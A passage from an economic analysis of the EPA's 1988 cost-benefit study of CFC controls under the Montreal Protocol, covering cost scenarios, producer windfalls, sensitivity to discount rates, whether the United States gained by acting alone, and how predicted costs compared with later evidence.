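Slow adoption would also leave the country dependent on chemicals that were not yet on the market. If the three main substitutes arrived two years late, real costs to 2000 in the slow scenario would rise from $2.7 billion to $4.3 billion. In 1993 firms would have no way to make the required cut, and the price increase would reach $50 a kilogram, the highest the EPA allowed in its model. In the fast scenario the same delay would cost only about $20 million, because firms would mostly be using cheaper methods.

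Both scenarios omitted some costs, including those of temporary layoffs, paperwork and any hazards of the substitutes. For some CFCs, as much as 20 percent of the supply could not be traced to a particular use. When the agency assigned much of this unexplained use to car repair, where reductions are expensive, estimated costs through 2000 rose by a fifth, but those over the longer period hardly changed. The EPA still thought its long-run estimates were probably too high, because it could not include ways of reducing CFC use that had not yet been invented.

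### Payments to CFC producers

The higher price of scarce CFCs would be a transfer from buyers to producers, like the permit payments in RAND's 1980 study, so the EPA reported it separately. It counted only the extra labour, equipment and materials as real costs of the rule.

Real costs and transfers can be very different. In the first year of the freeze, under slow adoption, the real cost would be $47 million and the transfers $2,030 million. Firms would need to give up only a small quantity of CFCs that year, but buyers would pay an extra $6.69 for each of the about 300 million kilograms they still used. As the limits tightened, real costs would grow and buyers would pay the higher price on fewer kilograms. By 2025 the real cost would be $1,240 million a year and the transfers $938 million.

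The distinction between real costs and transfers helps in comparing the EPA's estimates with Fay's forecast that the rule would cost industry $5.5 billion by 2010. For a company that buys CFCs, a transfer is as much a cost as a new machine. Real costs and transfers together came to about $3 billion by 2000 in the fast scenario and $10 billion in the slow one. Fay's figure lies between these totals, so the industry group and the agency did not disagree greatly about the burden on business.

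Under the proposed rule, the five American producers and the few importers would receive quotas based on their 1986 sales, so they would collect the transfers. DeCanio, who had helped calculate the benefits for the White House in 1987, warned of the danger in a 1988 paper that the EPA discussed in the RIA. He compared the quotas to a cartel, in which companies agree to restrict output and raise the price. The same companies were developing the substitutes and testing their toxicity together. They could delay a cheap substitute by ordering another round of tests, and in the slow scenario a one-year delay would bring them another $2.7 billion in transfers.

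DeCanio recommended charging producers a fee for each kilogram, which would remove the windfall and the reason for delay. The fee would not raise the price if it was smaller than the increase scarcity had already caused. Buyers would still compete for the same limited quantity, and the government would collect money that otherwise went to the producers. Producers replied that they needed the extra income to develop substitutes, but a consultant's report estimated their research spending at about $30 million in 1987, far less than the transfers. The EPA concluded that quotas were the most straightforward way to apply the limits and that a fee would remove the incentive to delay.

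### Results for worldwide controls

The EPA compared six levels of control that many countries would apply together. The table shows benefits to Americans born before 2075 and American costs through 2075. All figures are present values at a 2 percent discount rate, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| Controls | Benefits | Costs, fast adoption | Costs, slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze CFCs at the 1986 level | 3,314 | 7 | 19 |
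| Freeze, then cut by 20% | 3,396 | 12 | 28 |
| Freeze, then cut by 50% | 3,488 | 18 | 37 |
| Freeze, then cut by 80% | 3,553 | 29 | 62 |
| Cut CFCs by 50% and freeze halons (closest to the treaty) | 3,575 | 21 | 40 |
| The same, but the United States cuts CFCs by 80% | 3,589 | 32 | 65 |

The costs come from the agency's detailed chapter on industry. The agency's summary table has lower figures for fast adoption in three of the cases: $13 billion for the 50 percent cut, $22 billion for the 80 percent cut and $24 billion for the last row. The chapter's figures are more consistent with one another, since they imply that freezing halons costs about $3 billion whether firms adopt alternatives quickly or slowly, while the summary's figures imply $8 billion under fast adoption.

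For the controls closest to the treaty, the benefits are about 170 times the costs with fast adoption and 90 times with slow adoption. These ratios do not measure the return on American spending, because they compare the costs to Americans with the benefits Americans would get from cuts in dozens of countries. The EPA collected no information on costs abroad and did not count benefits to foreigners. When the agency analyzed a separate case in which only the United States applied the controls, the benefits were much smaller but still far above the costs.

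The treaty's benefits would exceed its costs even if the analysis included foreign costs. If all the other countries together spent five times as much as the United States under slow adoption, the total cost would be about $240 billion. The benefits to Americans alone would be nearly 15 times that.

As in Moore's calculation, most of the gain comes from stopping the growth in CFC use. The freeze alone accounts for 93 percent of the benefits of the treaty-like controls. The next table shows each step separately, in billions of dollars.

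| Step | Added benefits | Added costs, fast adoption | Added costs, slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze CFCs | 3,314 | 7 | 19 |
| Go from a freeze to a 20% cut | 82 | 5 | 8 |
| Go from 20% to 50% | 92 | 6 | 9 |
| Add a freeze on halons | 87 | 3 | 3 |
| United States alone goes from 50% to 80% | 14 | 11 | 26 |

Each step in the treaty was worth taking by this test. Deepening the cut from 20 to 50 percent, which had divided Reagan's cabinet, would bring benefits of at least ten times its cost. Freezing halons had an even higher ratio of benefits to costs, although the cabinet had given it much less attention.

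The net benefit of the final step, a deeper American cut, is doubtful. Counting only health benefits, the EPA found that the cut could gain or lose $11 billion, depending on how quickly industry adapted. The environmental benefits it had managed to value would add less than $1 billion. The loss arises because the United States would pay for the entire extra cut while other countries stopped at 50 percent.

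If every participating country raised its cut from 50 to 80 percent, the American cost would be the same $11 billion to $26 billion, but the benefit to Americans would be $65 billion. The agency's figures therefore supported a stricter treaty as well as the one that governments had signed. Thomas had once wanted a 95 percent cut. By December 1987 he believed, as he told the Los Angeles Times, that new research showed a 50 percent cut was enough to maintain the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council, whose lawsuit had forced the EPA to decide, called the rule too weak and too slow.

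### Counting benefits that arrive after the costs

CFC controls cost money immediately, but their benefits continue for generations. The EPA put the atmospheric lifetime of CFC-12 at nearly 140 years, so more than a third of the gas released is still in the air after that time. Skin cancer also depends on exposure built up over a lifetime. If the agency had stopped counting costs and benefits in 2075, it would have included the cost of controls in 2070 but left out nearly all the cancers those controls would prevent.

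The agency instead compared costs through 2075 with benefits to everyone born before 2075. It counted cancers avoided as late as 2165 because it assumed that nobody lives past 90. This rule created a smaller problem in the other direction. Someone born in 2060 would also benefit from controls that the country paid for after 2075, but the comparison left out those later costs.

The EPA made a second comparison for the years after 2075. Under the treaty-like controls, people born from 2075 onward would gain $680 billion by 2165, while the controls in those years would cost $7 billion to $13 billion. Because these later benefits exceeded the costs, the agency argued that it could compare the earlier benefits and costs directly.

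That reasoning is a little too generous, because controls before 2075 would also produce part of the $680 billion. Adding the two periods together avoids this problem. Benefits through 2165 are then about $4,255 billion and costs are between $28 billion and $53 billion, a ratio of at least 80 to 1. Any benefits after 2165 would be additional.

### Sensitivity tests

The EPA repeated the calculation for the treaty-like controls under more than twenty alternative assumptions. In these tests, it counted only the value of prevented deaths and used the costs from the fast scenario. The table lists the main results in billions of dollars.

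| Assumption | Value of prevented deaths | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 3,440 | 21 |
| Discount rate of zero | 43,214 | 60 |
| Discount rate of 6% | 54 | 5 |
| $2 million per life | 2,293 | 21 |
| $12 million per life | 13,761 | 21 |
| Value of life grows half as fast | 1,746 | 21 |
| Cancer responds less to ultraviolet light | 1,845 | 21 |
| CFC use grows more slowly before 2000 | 3,056 | 18 |
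| Ozone loss never exceeds 30% | 1,947 | 21 |
| Death rates from all causes after age 35 fall by 75% by 2100 | 1,110 | 21 |
| Fewer countries take part | 3,365 | 21 |
| Controls do not slow the growth in demand for CFCs | 3,398 | 51 |
| Discount rate of 6% and $2 million per life | 36 | 5 |

The discount rate affects the results far more than anything else. Raising it from 2 to 6 percent reduces the benefits by 98 percent. It also reduces the costs by three-quarters, because many of them would come late in the twenty-first century. At 6 percent, the benefits are $54 billion, still about 11 times the costs. The average prevented death is then valued at about $15,000, nearly twice as much as the death in 2110 in the earlier example, because deaths in the next few decades make up most of the total.

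The EPA also tested a rate of 1 percent, but the benefits it printed for that test, $10,908 billion, are probably a mistake. That test valued a life at $3 million. Another test at the same rate valued a life at $12 million and gave benefits of $47,148 billion. The first figure should be a quarter of the second, which is $11,787 billion.

Several of these tests address the weaknesses in the estimate of deaths. If ozone loss never exceeded 30 percent, the benefits would fall by more than two-fifths. Large improvements in medicine would reduce them by two-thirds. Neither change comes close to reversing the result, because the main estimate of benefits is so much larger than the costs.

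The most important assumption in the EPA's cost estimates was that controls would turn inventors and manufacturers away from CFCs, so that underlying demand would grow more slowly than it would without regulation. The EPA called this "technological rechanneling". In the main estimate for the treaty-like controls, demand in rich countries grows at about three-eighths of the uncontrolled rate. Without this slowdown, the United States would have to replace a steadily growing quantity of CFCs, and the cost would be $51 billion instead of $21 billion, even if firms adopted alternatives quickly. The assumption was reasonable, since companies do less research on products that they expect the government to restrict. But the best-known cost figure depends on it as much as on how fast firms adopt alternatives.

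The agency changed most of its assumptions one at a time. The least favourable combination it tested, a 6 percent discount rate and a value of $2 million per life, still gave benefits of $36 billion against costs of $5 billion. By a rough calculation, the benefits would fall to about $19 billion if cancer also responded less to ultraviolet light, and slow adoption would raise the costs to about $10 billion. Also assuming that controls do not slow demand could remove most or all of the remaining net benefit. The costs of the treaty-like controls could therefore exceed the value of the deaths prevented, but only if several unfavourable assumptions were true together.

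In this analysis, the discount rate affected how deep the cuts should be much more than whether to control CFCs at all. Under the same harsh test, a CFC freeze has net benefits of $30 billion, a 20 or 50 percent cut $31 billion, and an 80 percent cut $29 billion. Someone who discounts the future heavily would still want a freeze but would see little reason to go beyond it, while at a 2 percent discount rate each worldwide cut is clearly worth making.

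James Hammitt, who had projected CFC use for the EPA while at RAND, judged in 1997 that even a qualitative comparison of benefits and costs supported regulation. This is convincing for a freeze. Someone could have chosen one without a value of life or a discount rate, knowing only that CFCs might cause many deaths, that the damage would last for a century, and that industry could stop the growth in CFC use for a few billion dollars. The detailed figures were more useful for the remaining choices. A qualitative comparison would not have shown that the United States might lose by making an 80 percent cut when other countries stopped at 50 percent, or that CFC producers could collect more from the rule than their customers spent on alternatives.

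### Changes between the draft and the final version

The EPA received 497 comments on the proposed rule and the draft RIA. The largest revisions to the RIA were to its cost estimates. Companies supplied new information about their processes, and the agency added technologies that had emerged since it wrote the draft. It also added scenarios to show how much the speed of technical progress would affect costs. It revised its analysis of the effect on small businesses after hearing from foam manufacturers, and recalculated recordkeeping costs.

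The agency also made revisions that affected the benefits. It raised its growth rates, added the tests on medical progress, and replaced its estimates of CFC use with figures that companies had reported for 1986 production and trade. Its main conclusion remained that the benefits far exceeded the costs under virtually every set of assumptions it had tried.

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone loss was becoming more severe. This was the most important new evidence, but the EPA said it had come too late to consider fully, so the agency still based the benefits in the final August RIA on older projections of ozone loss.

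## Whether the United States gained by acting alone

In its final RIA of August 1988, the EPA also analyzed a case in which the United States made the treaty's cuts and no other country restricted CFCs or halons. It estimated that Americans born before 2075 would gain $1,373 billion. The cuts would cost $21 billion if industry adopted alternatives quickly and $40 billion if it adopted them slowly. Like the RIA's other main results, these are present values in 1985 dollars at a 2 percent discount rate. The benefits are 34 times even the higher cost.

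Sunstein reprinted the lower-cost version of these figures in 2007 to help explain why the American government had taken such a strong position. The figures are better evidence of what the country stood to gain than of what officials believed during the negotiations. By July 1988, 37 countries had signed the treaty, and the EPA included the US-only case "for comparison purposes only". The case may already have been in the draft RIA of December 1987, since the agency did not list it among its major changes to the draft. But even the draft came three months after governments had adopted the treaty.

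Earlier official estimates covered only parts of this comparison. The EPA's 1980 calculation for a 70 percent American cut put no dollar value on the cancers prevented, and Moore's May 1987 memo valued prevented deaths only for the draft treaty.

### What the American cuts would achieve

The table compares the US-only case with the controls closest to the treaty. All figures except those in the first row are in billions of dollars.

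| | United States alone | Treaty-like controls |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer deaths prevented | 1.2 million | 3.65 million |
| Value of preventing those deaths | 1,324 | 3,440 |
| Value of preventing skin cancer cases and cataracts | 29 | 77 |
| Environmental benefits | 20 | 58 |
| Total benefits to people born before 2075 | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Benefits to people born from 2075 onward | 53 | 680 |
| American costs to 2075 | 21–40 | 21–40 |

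Acting alone would prevent a third as many deaths as the treaty but bring 38 percent of its benefits. The average prevented death is worth $1.1 million in the US-only case and about $940,000 under the treaty, because the deaths prevented by US cuts alone would have come earlier, so their value is discounted less.

American cuts alone would delay most of the ozone loss without preventing it. The EPA projected these losses, as a percentage of the ozone present in 1985:

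| Year | No controls | United States alone | Treaty-like controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2050 | 15.7 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| 2075 | 50.0 | 27.4 | 1.9 |
| 2100 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 1.2 |

Interpolating between these dates shows that American cuts would delay a 10.3 percent loss by about ten years, to 2050. They would delay a 27.4 percent loss by about 15 years and a 49 percent loss by about 25 years.

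The delay would be this short because most of the growth in CFC use would happen abroad. In 1986 Americans used about 300 million of the world's 1 billion kilograms, weighted by effect on ozone. At the growth rates the EPA assumed, uncontrolled American use would reach about 1.5 billion kilograms by 2050, but world use would exceed 7 billion. If the United States cut its use to 150 million kilograms, other countries would still use more than five times as much in 2050 as the whole world did in 1986.

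A 15-year delay would nevertheless be very valuable because ozone loss would be rising so steeply. In 2075 the ozone layer would be depleted by 27 percent instead of 50 percent, and Americans living in the second half of the century would receive much less UV-B. People born from 2075 onward would receive only $53 billion in benefits, less than a twelfth of what they would receive under the treaty. That still exceeds the $7 billion to $13 billion that the controls would cost between 2076 and 2165, although cuts made before 2075 would produce part of the $53 billion.

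### How the assumptions affect the result

In this case, the EPA assumed that American controls would not affect the growth of CFC use in any other country. This assumption combines several claims, which bias the result in different directions.

One assumption in the EPA's estimate is that no other government would ever act. If other countries restricted CFCs in 2010 or 2020 for their own reasons, the American cuts would prevent fewer deaths than the agency estimated. This is because ozone loss accelerates in the EPA's projections as chlorine builds up, so an extra kilogram of CFC does the most damage when everyone else is releasing CFCs too. Several governments had already banned CFC sprays, and Canada, Norway, Finland and New Zealand joined the United States in pressing for strict controls during the talks.

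The EPA also assumed that CFC production and use would not move to countries without restrictions, a problem known as leakage. The proposed rule limited both production and imports of CFCs, but a company could have used CFCs abroad to make foam or clean circuit boards and then sold the products to Americans. Sunstein cites DuPont's warning that without broad participation, other manufacturers would move production to countries outside the agreement. Europe replaced the United States as the leading source of CFC emissions after the American spray ban of 1978, but this is weak evidence of leakage because Europe would have taken the lead even if its emissions had not changed.

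Ignoring leakage makes acting alone look better than it was, but leakage would have had to be almost complete to reverse the result. Suppose that a fraction L of the American reduction reappears abroad and that the benefits shrink in proportion. Acting alone is still worthwhile as long as:

$1,373 billion × (1 − L) > cost

With slow adoption and a cost of $40 billion, this holds until L reaches 97 percent. The calculation leaves out the lost profits and wages of American firms whose business moved abroad. Including these losses would lower the limit somewhat.

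American innovation, on the other hand, could have reduced CFC use abroad. In its analysis of the treaty, the EPA assumed that CFC use in countries outside the agreement would grow more slowly than without controls, partly because companies in rich countries would pass on new technology and refuse products made with the old. It assumed no such effect in the US-only case, so its estimate of the benefits there is too low. If American substitutes slowed foreign growth only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.25 percent a year between 1990 and 2050, foreign use in 2050 would be 14 percent lower. That reduction of about 750 million kilograms is more than half the size of the American cut.

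The EPA was more optimistic about innovation in the United States. It assumed that American demand for CFCs would slow as much in the US-only case as under the treaty, so it used the same cost for both. But companies would have had less reason to develop substitutes for one country than for the whole industrial world. Based on the agency's test of the treaty-like controls, the cost with fast adoption would rise from $21 billion to $51 billion if American demand did not slow at all. The benefits would still be about 27 times the cost.

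The 50 percent limit on ozone loss affects this case more than the others. In the EPA's model, ozone loss would reach the limit just before 2075 without controls and soon after 2100 with American cuts, and from then on the two futures would be identical. Taken literally, this means that Americans could then abandon the controls and lose nothing. In reality, CFCs would go on accumulating, and the American cuts would probably still make some difference.

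When the agency tested a limit of 95 percent for the treaty-like controls, the number of additional deaths without controls rose from 3.7 million to 5.1 million, and the value of the deaths prevented rose from $3,440 billion to $4,415 billion. The agency published no such test for the US-only case, but the benefits of acting alone would also have risen, because a higher limit would add harm to the no-controls case decades before it added any to the US-only case.

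A lower limit would have the opposite effect. If ozone loss could never exceed 30 percent, the gap between the two cases in 2075 would shrink from about 23 percentage points to less than 3. In that test, the treaty's benefits fall by more than two-fifths, and the benefits of acting alone would probably fall by well over half. Much of the $1,373 billion therefore depends on the model's predictions for worldwide losses of between 30 and 50 percent, far larger than any that scientists had observed. But even a third of the estimated benefit would be more than ten times the higher cost.

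Under its least favourable assumptions, a 6 percent discount rate and a value of $2 million per life, the EPA found that acting alone would prevent deaths worth $19 billion and cost $5 billion. Under its most favourable assumptions, a 1 percent rate and $12 million per life, the figures were $16,876 billion and $35 billion. Acting alone achieves more than half of the treaty's benefits under the least favourable assumptions, compared with 38 percent in the main estimate. The share is higher because a high discount rate gives little weight to people in the twenty-second century, for whom other countries' participation matters most.

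The harshest test leaves less room for error than the main estimate. Slow adoption would raise the cost to about $10 billion by a rough calculation, and leakage of about half would then eliminate the net benefit. So would a weaker response of skin cancer to ultraviolet light, which reduces the estimated benefits by almost half. Someone who discounted the future at 6 percent could reasonably have doubted that the United States should act alone. At 2 percent, none of these problems alone comes close to eliminating the net benefit.

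### Why ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma

Economists often compare international environmental problems to the prisoner's dilemma, and Scott Barrett (1999) observed that shared international problems resemble it in their simplest forms. In this game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Pollution that crosses borders can have this structure. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each country waits for the others to act.

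The EPA's estimates can be arranged as the payoffs in such a game between the United States and the rest of the world. The table shows the net benefit to Americans in billions of dollars.

| | Other countries do not cut | Other countries make the treaty's cuts |
|---|---|---|
| United States does not cut | 0 | Roughly 3,300 to 3,450 |
| United States makes the treaty's cuts | 1,333 to 1,352 | 3,535 to 3,554 |

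A country is in a prisoner's dilemma only if it would lose by cutting alone and would also gain by staying out while others cut. The United States was not in that position, because the left-hand column shows a net benefit of more than $1,300 billion from cutting alone.

The right-hand column shows whether Americans could have done even better if other countries had cut CFCs and the United States had not. The EPA never analyzed that case, and Sunstein's table has no figure for it, so the top right entry is a rough estimate based on two of the agency's other results.

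One estimate comes from the case in which the United States cuts CFC use by 80 percent while other countries stop at 50 percent. The extra cut removes about 90 million kilograms of American CFC use a year and brings benefits of $14 billion. If the United States stayed out of the treaty, its use through 2075 would average nearly 900 million kilograms a year more than the treaty allowed, about ten times the amount removed by the extra cut. At the same benefit per kilogram, staying out would cause Americans about $140 billion in additional harm.

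A comparison with a worldwide freeze gives a higher figure. Under a freeze, the participating countries would use about 450 million kilograms a year more than under a 50 percent cut, and halons would remain uncontrolled. The EPA estimated that the freeze would produce $261 billion less in benefits than the treaty-like controls. Uncontrolled growth in American use would add more CFCs than those 450 million kilograms a year, though later in the century, so a similar loss is plausible.

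Both estimates are well above the cuts' cost of $21 billion to $40 billion. On the EPA's main assumptions, the United States gained by cutting whatever other countries did. This supports Sunstein's statement that there was "no incentive to defect", but the gain was much smaller than his table suggests. If other countries were already cutting, Americans would gain perhaps $100 billion to $240 billion net by joining them, not $1,352 billion.

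That gain disappears in the harshest test, because the treaty-like controls are then worth only $5 billion more to Americans than a worldwide freeze, and the American cuts cost $5 billion or more. The United States would still gain by acting if nobody else did. But if others were certain to act, it could do about as well by staying out, and better if its industry adapted slowly. Each country would then have a reason to wait for another to act first.

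### Why the United States still needed a treaty

The participation of other countries would add about $2,200 billion to American benefits, more than the United States could achieve on its own, without adding to American costs. A country can therefore have good reason both to act alone and to seek a treaty. Sunstein himself notes that the United States would do much better in the long run if developing countries took part, because their share of emissions was growing.

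The size of that gain also helps explain why the CEA could reasonably oppose acting alone in 1987, even though the RIA later showed that doing so would pay. Suppose that the United States intends to make the cuts eventually in any case. If p is the chance that a treaty follows, its expected net benefit, with fast adoption, is:

$1,352 billion + p × $2,202 billion

The first part is the same whether the United States acts before the talks or only after they fail, apart from the harm from a few years' delay. The better course is the one that makes a treaty more likely. Each percentage point added to the probability of a treaty is worth $22 billion, slightly more than the cuts would cost.

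American cuts might have raised that probability by showing other governments that substitutes worked, or lowered it by reducing the pressure on them to act, as the EPA had feared in 1980. The CEA's caution therefore made sense as a bargaining tactic, but it would have been a serious mistake if the talks had failed and the United States had then done nothing.

Other countries did not all face the same payoffs. A rough scaling of the EPA's figures shows which of them could also have gained by acting alone. Imagine a country with 1/n of the American population that otherwise resembles the United States. Its cuts would cost 1/n as much and save about 1/n as much ozone, but only 1/n as many of its own citizens would benefit. Its ratio of benefits to costs would therefore be about 1/n of the American ratio:

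benefits / costs ≈ 65/n with fast adoption, or 34/n with slow adoption

The United States had about 240 million people, so a country of roughly 4 to 7 million would have broken even. Britain, with nearly a quarter of the American population, would have gained roughly 8 to 15 times its costs. Lower income, a cloudier climate or lower CFC use would change those figures, but probably not enough to eliminate the gain.

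Britain nevertheless opposed strict controls for years. As Orszag and Dinan (2011) summarize it, Sunstein argues that the two governments perceived the domestic costs and benefits differently. Britain's main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, had great influence on the government, and CFC exports earned the country foreign exchange. Sunstein allows that the European governments may have misjudged their own interests. If so, the payoffs explain less than he suggests. A government can resist a measure that would benefit its citizens if a few companies would bear the cost and most of the benefit would go to people not yet born.

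Poorer countries had less to gain from controls. Sunstein notes that skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people, and poorer people can also afford to pay less to avoid a given risk. India and China argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had released more than 90 percent of its CFCs. The parties eventually gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and created a fund for them, paid for by rich countries and initially worth $400 million. If the fund secured even 1 percent of the $2,200 billion that foreign participation was worth to Americans, the United States could have paid the whole sum and gained more than 50 times as much.

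Barrett and Sunstein agree that the United States could gain by acting alone. Sunstein took the EPA's figures from Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), and describes Barrett as giving more attention to enforcement and to leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the agreement. Meetings and shared science might have been enough if governments had only lacked information about their own interests, but if leakage was possible, the treaty also needed penalties. The Montreal Protocol included trade sanctions, which made it more expensive for countries to stay out and less profitable for producers to move to those that did. The United States could not have created such a system by cutting its own CFC use.

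The treaty also enlarged the market for substitutes. According to Sunstein, DuPont and other American producers were more willing to develop substitutes if they expected to sell them internationally. The EPA estimated the same costs for the US-only and treaty cases, so it probably understated the advantage of the treaty.

### Did countries cut CFCs voluntarily?

Many countries reduced their CFC emissions before the treaty required them to. If they did so purely out of self-interest, the treaty may have added little in its early years. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested this in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, using data on national cuts in the late 1980s.

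Ozone protection is a pure public good, meaning every country receives it whether or not it pays, and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. The theory the two economists used assumes that each country does what is best for itself, given what the others are doing. Economists call this Nash behaviour, after the mathematician John Nash. The theory leads to a prediction about income.

In a simple version, country i has an income of w_i. It spends g_i on ozone protection and x_i on everything else. All countries enjoy the same total protection, G, so countries with the same tastes face the same choice between more protection and more of everything else. Every country that contributes will therefore stop at the same level of other spending, x*, which gives:

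g_i = w_i − x*

Countries with incomes below x* contribute nothing. Above that level, contributions rise in a straight line with income.

After allowing for differences in tastes, Murdoch and Sandler found a nearly linear relationship between national income and emission cuts, which became linear when they removed possible outliers. Countries with more political and civil freedom made significantly different cuts from other countries with the same income, and latitude had a marginally significant effect. They concluded that the cuts were consistent with Nash behaviour. In an earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (1994), they had gone further and suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". They also found that countries had behaved differently under a European agreement on sulphur, which they attributed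 to the uneven spread of sulphur pollution.

The data are the weakest part of the study. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that most of the emission figures were estimates filled in for missing values. They overstated the cuts relative to the figures countries had reported to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), and the estimation method seemed to create a false link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP figures, the linear relationship disappeared.

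Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that their figures, from the World Resources Institute, were the ones policymakers had at the time. They also warned that the UNEP data could be distorted because large producers probably stockpiled CFCs before converting their factories. The stockpiling objection is fair, but the argument about contemporary information is less convincing. It may justify using the old figures for what each government believed others were doing, but a government did not need an outside estimate to know what it was doing itself. Testing whether richer countries cut more requires data on their actual cuts.

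Even a reliable linear relationship would not show that countries had acted independently. Rich countries used more CFCs than poor ones, so if all of them had cut by the same percentage under a binding agreement, the richest countries would still have made the largest reductions. The test can show whether the cuts fit the theory of voluntary contributions, but it cannot easily rule out cooperation.

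Governments and companies may also have made the early cuts because they expected the treaty. Many of the cuts of the late 1980s came after serious negotiations began in December 1986 and after governments adopted the treaty in September 1987. A company that expected limits in 1989 had good reason to begin converting its factories in 1988. Sunstein, who relies on Murdoch and Sandler elsewhere in his article, concedes in a footnote that it is unclear whether most of the reductions would have happened without the "shadow of obligations". He suggests that the treaty may have encouraged them by spreading information, pushing companies to develop new technology, and giving governments a symbolic reason to act early.

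Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, examined whether each country's decision to ratify the treaty depended on the decisions of others, and rejected free riding as an explanation. Their result concerns joining an agreement that already contained trade sanctions, so it is weak evidence of how countries would have behaved without an agreement. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions under the treaty with those they would expect if countries did not cooperate. They concluded that without the treaty, CFC production would have tripled over fifty years. The EPA had similarly projected that use would grow by a factor of 3.4 over the same length of time. Both forecasts may be too high, since governments could have responded to new scientific evidence even without a treaty.

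American production in the 1980s does not fit well with the idea that the United States cut CFCs voluntarily. Sunstein wrote that the country had essentially complied with the Montreal Protocol before the treaty existed. The 1978 spray ban was a real unilateral cut, but it was inexpensive. In 1987 American production of both main CFCs rose by more than a tenth, although the treaty's first requirement was to hold use at the 1986 level. Production was still rising when the United States signed, even though it had more to gain from acting alone than perhaps any other country.

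## How the estimates compare with later evidence, 1988–2026

New measurements had made the EPA's ozone projections out of date before the agency published its final RIA. In October 1986 NASA and four other bodies, including the United Nations Environment Programme, set up the Ozone Trends Panel to find out whether the ozone layer had already begun to thin. More than 100 scientists reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data instead of relying on published results, and the panel announced its main findings in March 1988.

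After allowing for natural cycles, the panel found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 percent from 1969 to 1986. The winter loss was 2.3 to 6.2 percent, while most models gave 0.8 to 2.0 percent. In its no-controls case, the EPA had projected a worldwide loss of 1 percent between 1985 and 2000. The panel's and the EPA's figures cover different areas, but the latitudes where most Americans live had already lost more ozone than that before the EPA's projection began.

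The panel also corrected an error in the opposite direction. Satellite readings had suggested that the world was losing about 1 percent of its ozone each year, but the panel found that this figure relied on wrong assumptions about how fast a part of the instruments had degraded in orbit. The recalibrated readings showed a loss of 2 to 3 percent over seven years, some of it due to a decline in solar activity. Over Antarctica, spring ozone had fallen by more than half, and the panel concluded that industrial chlorine was the main cause. The cause had still been uncertain when the EPA left the ozone hole out of its estimates.

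In London in 1990, governments went beyond the 50 percent cut and agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and Congress wrote the same date into the Clean Air Act. *The High Cost of Cool* (Lieberman 1994), a report for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, describes how the deadline was then moved up. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned of severe ozone loss over North America that winter. The Senate unanimously urged an earlier deadline, and President George H. W. Bush moved it to the end of 1995. NASA reported that spring that the large loss had not happened, but the new deadline remained.

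The United States carried out a full phaseout, while the deepest cut the EPA had analyzed in 1988 was 80 percent. ICF analyzed the phaseout in 1992 and, according to Lieberman, put its cost at $9 billion through 2000 and its net benefits at as much as $31 trillion. That is nearly nine times the benefits the 1988 RIA estimated for controls like the treaty's.

### Predicted and actual costs

James Hammitt, who had worked on RAND's projections for the EPA, later checked the cost estimates against market prices. Because the government limited the quantity of CFCs on sale, the price at each level of use indicates the marginal cost of reducing use, meaning what it cost firms to give up the last kilogram.

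Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared these prices with RAND's predictions of May 1986 and the EPA's of August 1988. RAND's predictions, made sixteen months before the treaty, were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and slightly too low for the solvent CFC-113. The EPA's predictions appear to have been too low.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) summarizes an earlier version of Hammitt's study, which found that the EPA's slow-adoption scenario was reasonably accurate for the cuts of 40 to 60 percent that industry made in 1990 and 1991, but that its fast-adoption scenario was too optimistic. Hammitt attributed some of the error to the accelerated phaseout, which forced companies to make cuts before cheaper technologies were ready.

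This makes $40 billion a better estimate of the cost of the treaty-like controls than the $21 billion that Sunstein reprinted. With the higher figure, the ratio of benefits to costs falls from about 170 to about 90. But Hammitt's evidence covers only the first few years, and the EPA projected most of the costs for later years. Nobody can check those later costs, because the United States replaced the 50 percent cut with a phaseout.

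Harrington and his co-authors wanted to know whether regulators usually overestimate costs. They found 25 rules with both an official prediction and a detailed later study, and counted a prediction as accurate if the actual cost was within 25 percent of it or within its stated range. Total costs were lower than predicted for 12 rules and higher for 6.

The overestimates were partly due to new technology and partly due to rules that reduced pollution less than regulators expected, which lowered the benefits as well as the costs. Regulators also sometimes deliberately estimated the highest plausible cost to protect a rule from challenge in court. Companies complain when an agency's estimate is too low but have little reason to correct one that is too high. For EPA and workplace safety rules, the estimated cost per unit of pollution reduction was too low about as often as too high.

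*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) cautions that frequent overestimates do not prove bias. If a rule has a 90 percent chance of costing $5 million and a 10 percent chance of costing $55 million, an unbiased estimate is the average, $10 million, which will be too high nine times out of ten. The evidence is also limited. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) drew on studies of just 13 major EPA rules. The CFC case gives little support to the common claim that environmental rules always cost less than predicted, because the result depends on whether one starts from the 1986 or the 1988 estimate.

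### Lieberman's case that consumers paid heavily

Lieberman predicted in 1994 that the phaseout would cost Americans $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for refrigeration and air conditioning alone, or $445 to $994 per household.

| Item | Cost, 1994–2003 (billions) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Car and truck air conditioners | $28.0–42.0 | 140 million vehicles each need two services that cost $100–150 more |
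| Energy | $0–32.1 | Equipment without CFCs may be less efficient |
| Household refrigerators | $4.0–8.0 | New models cost $50–100 more |
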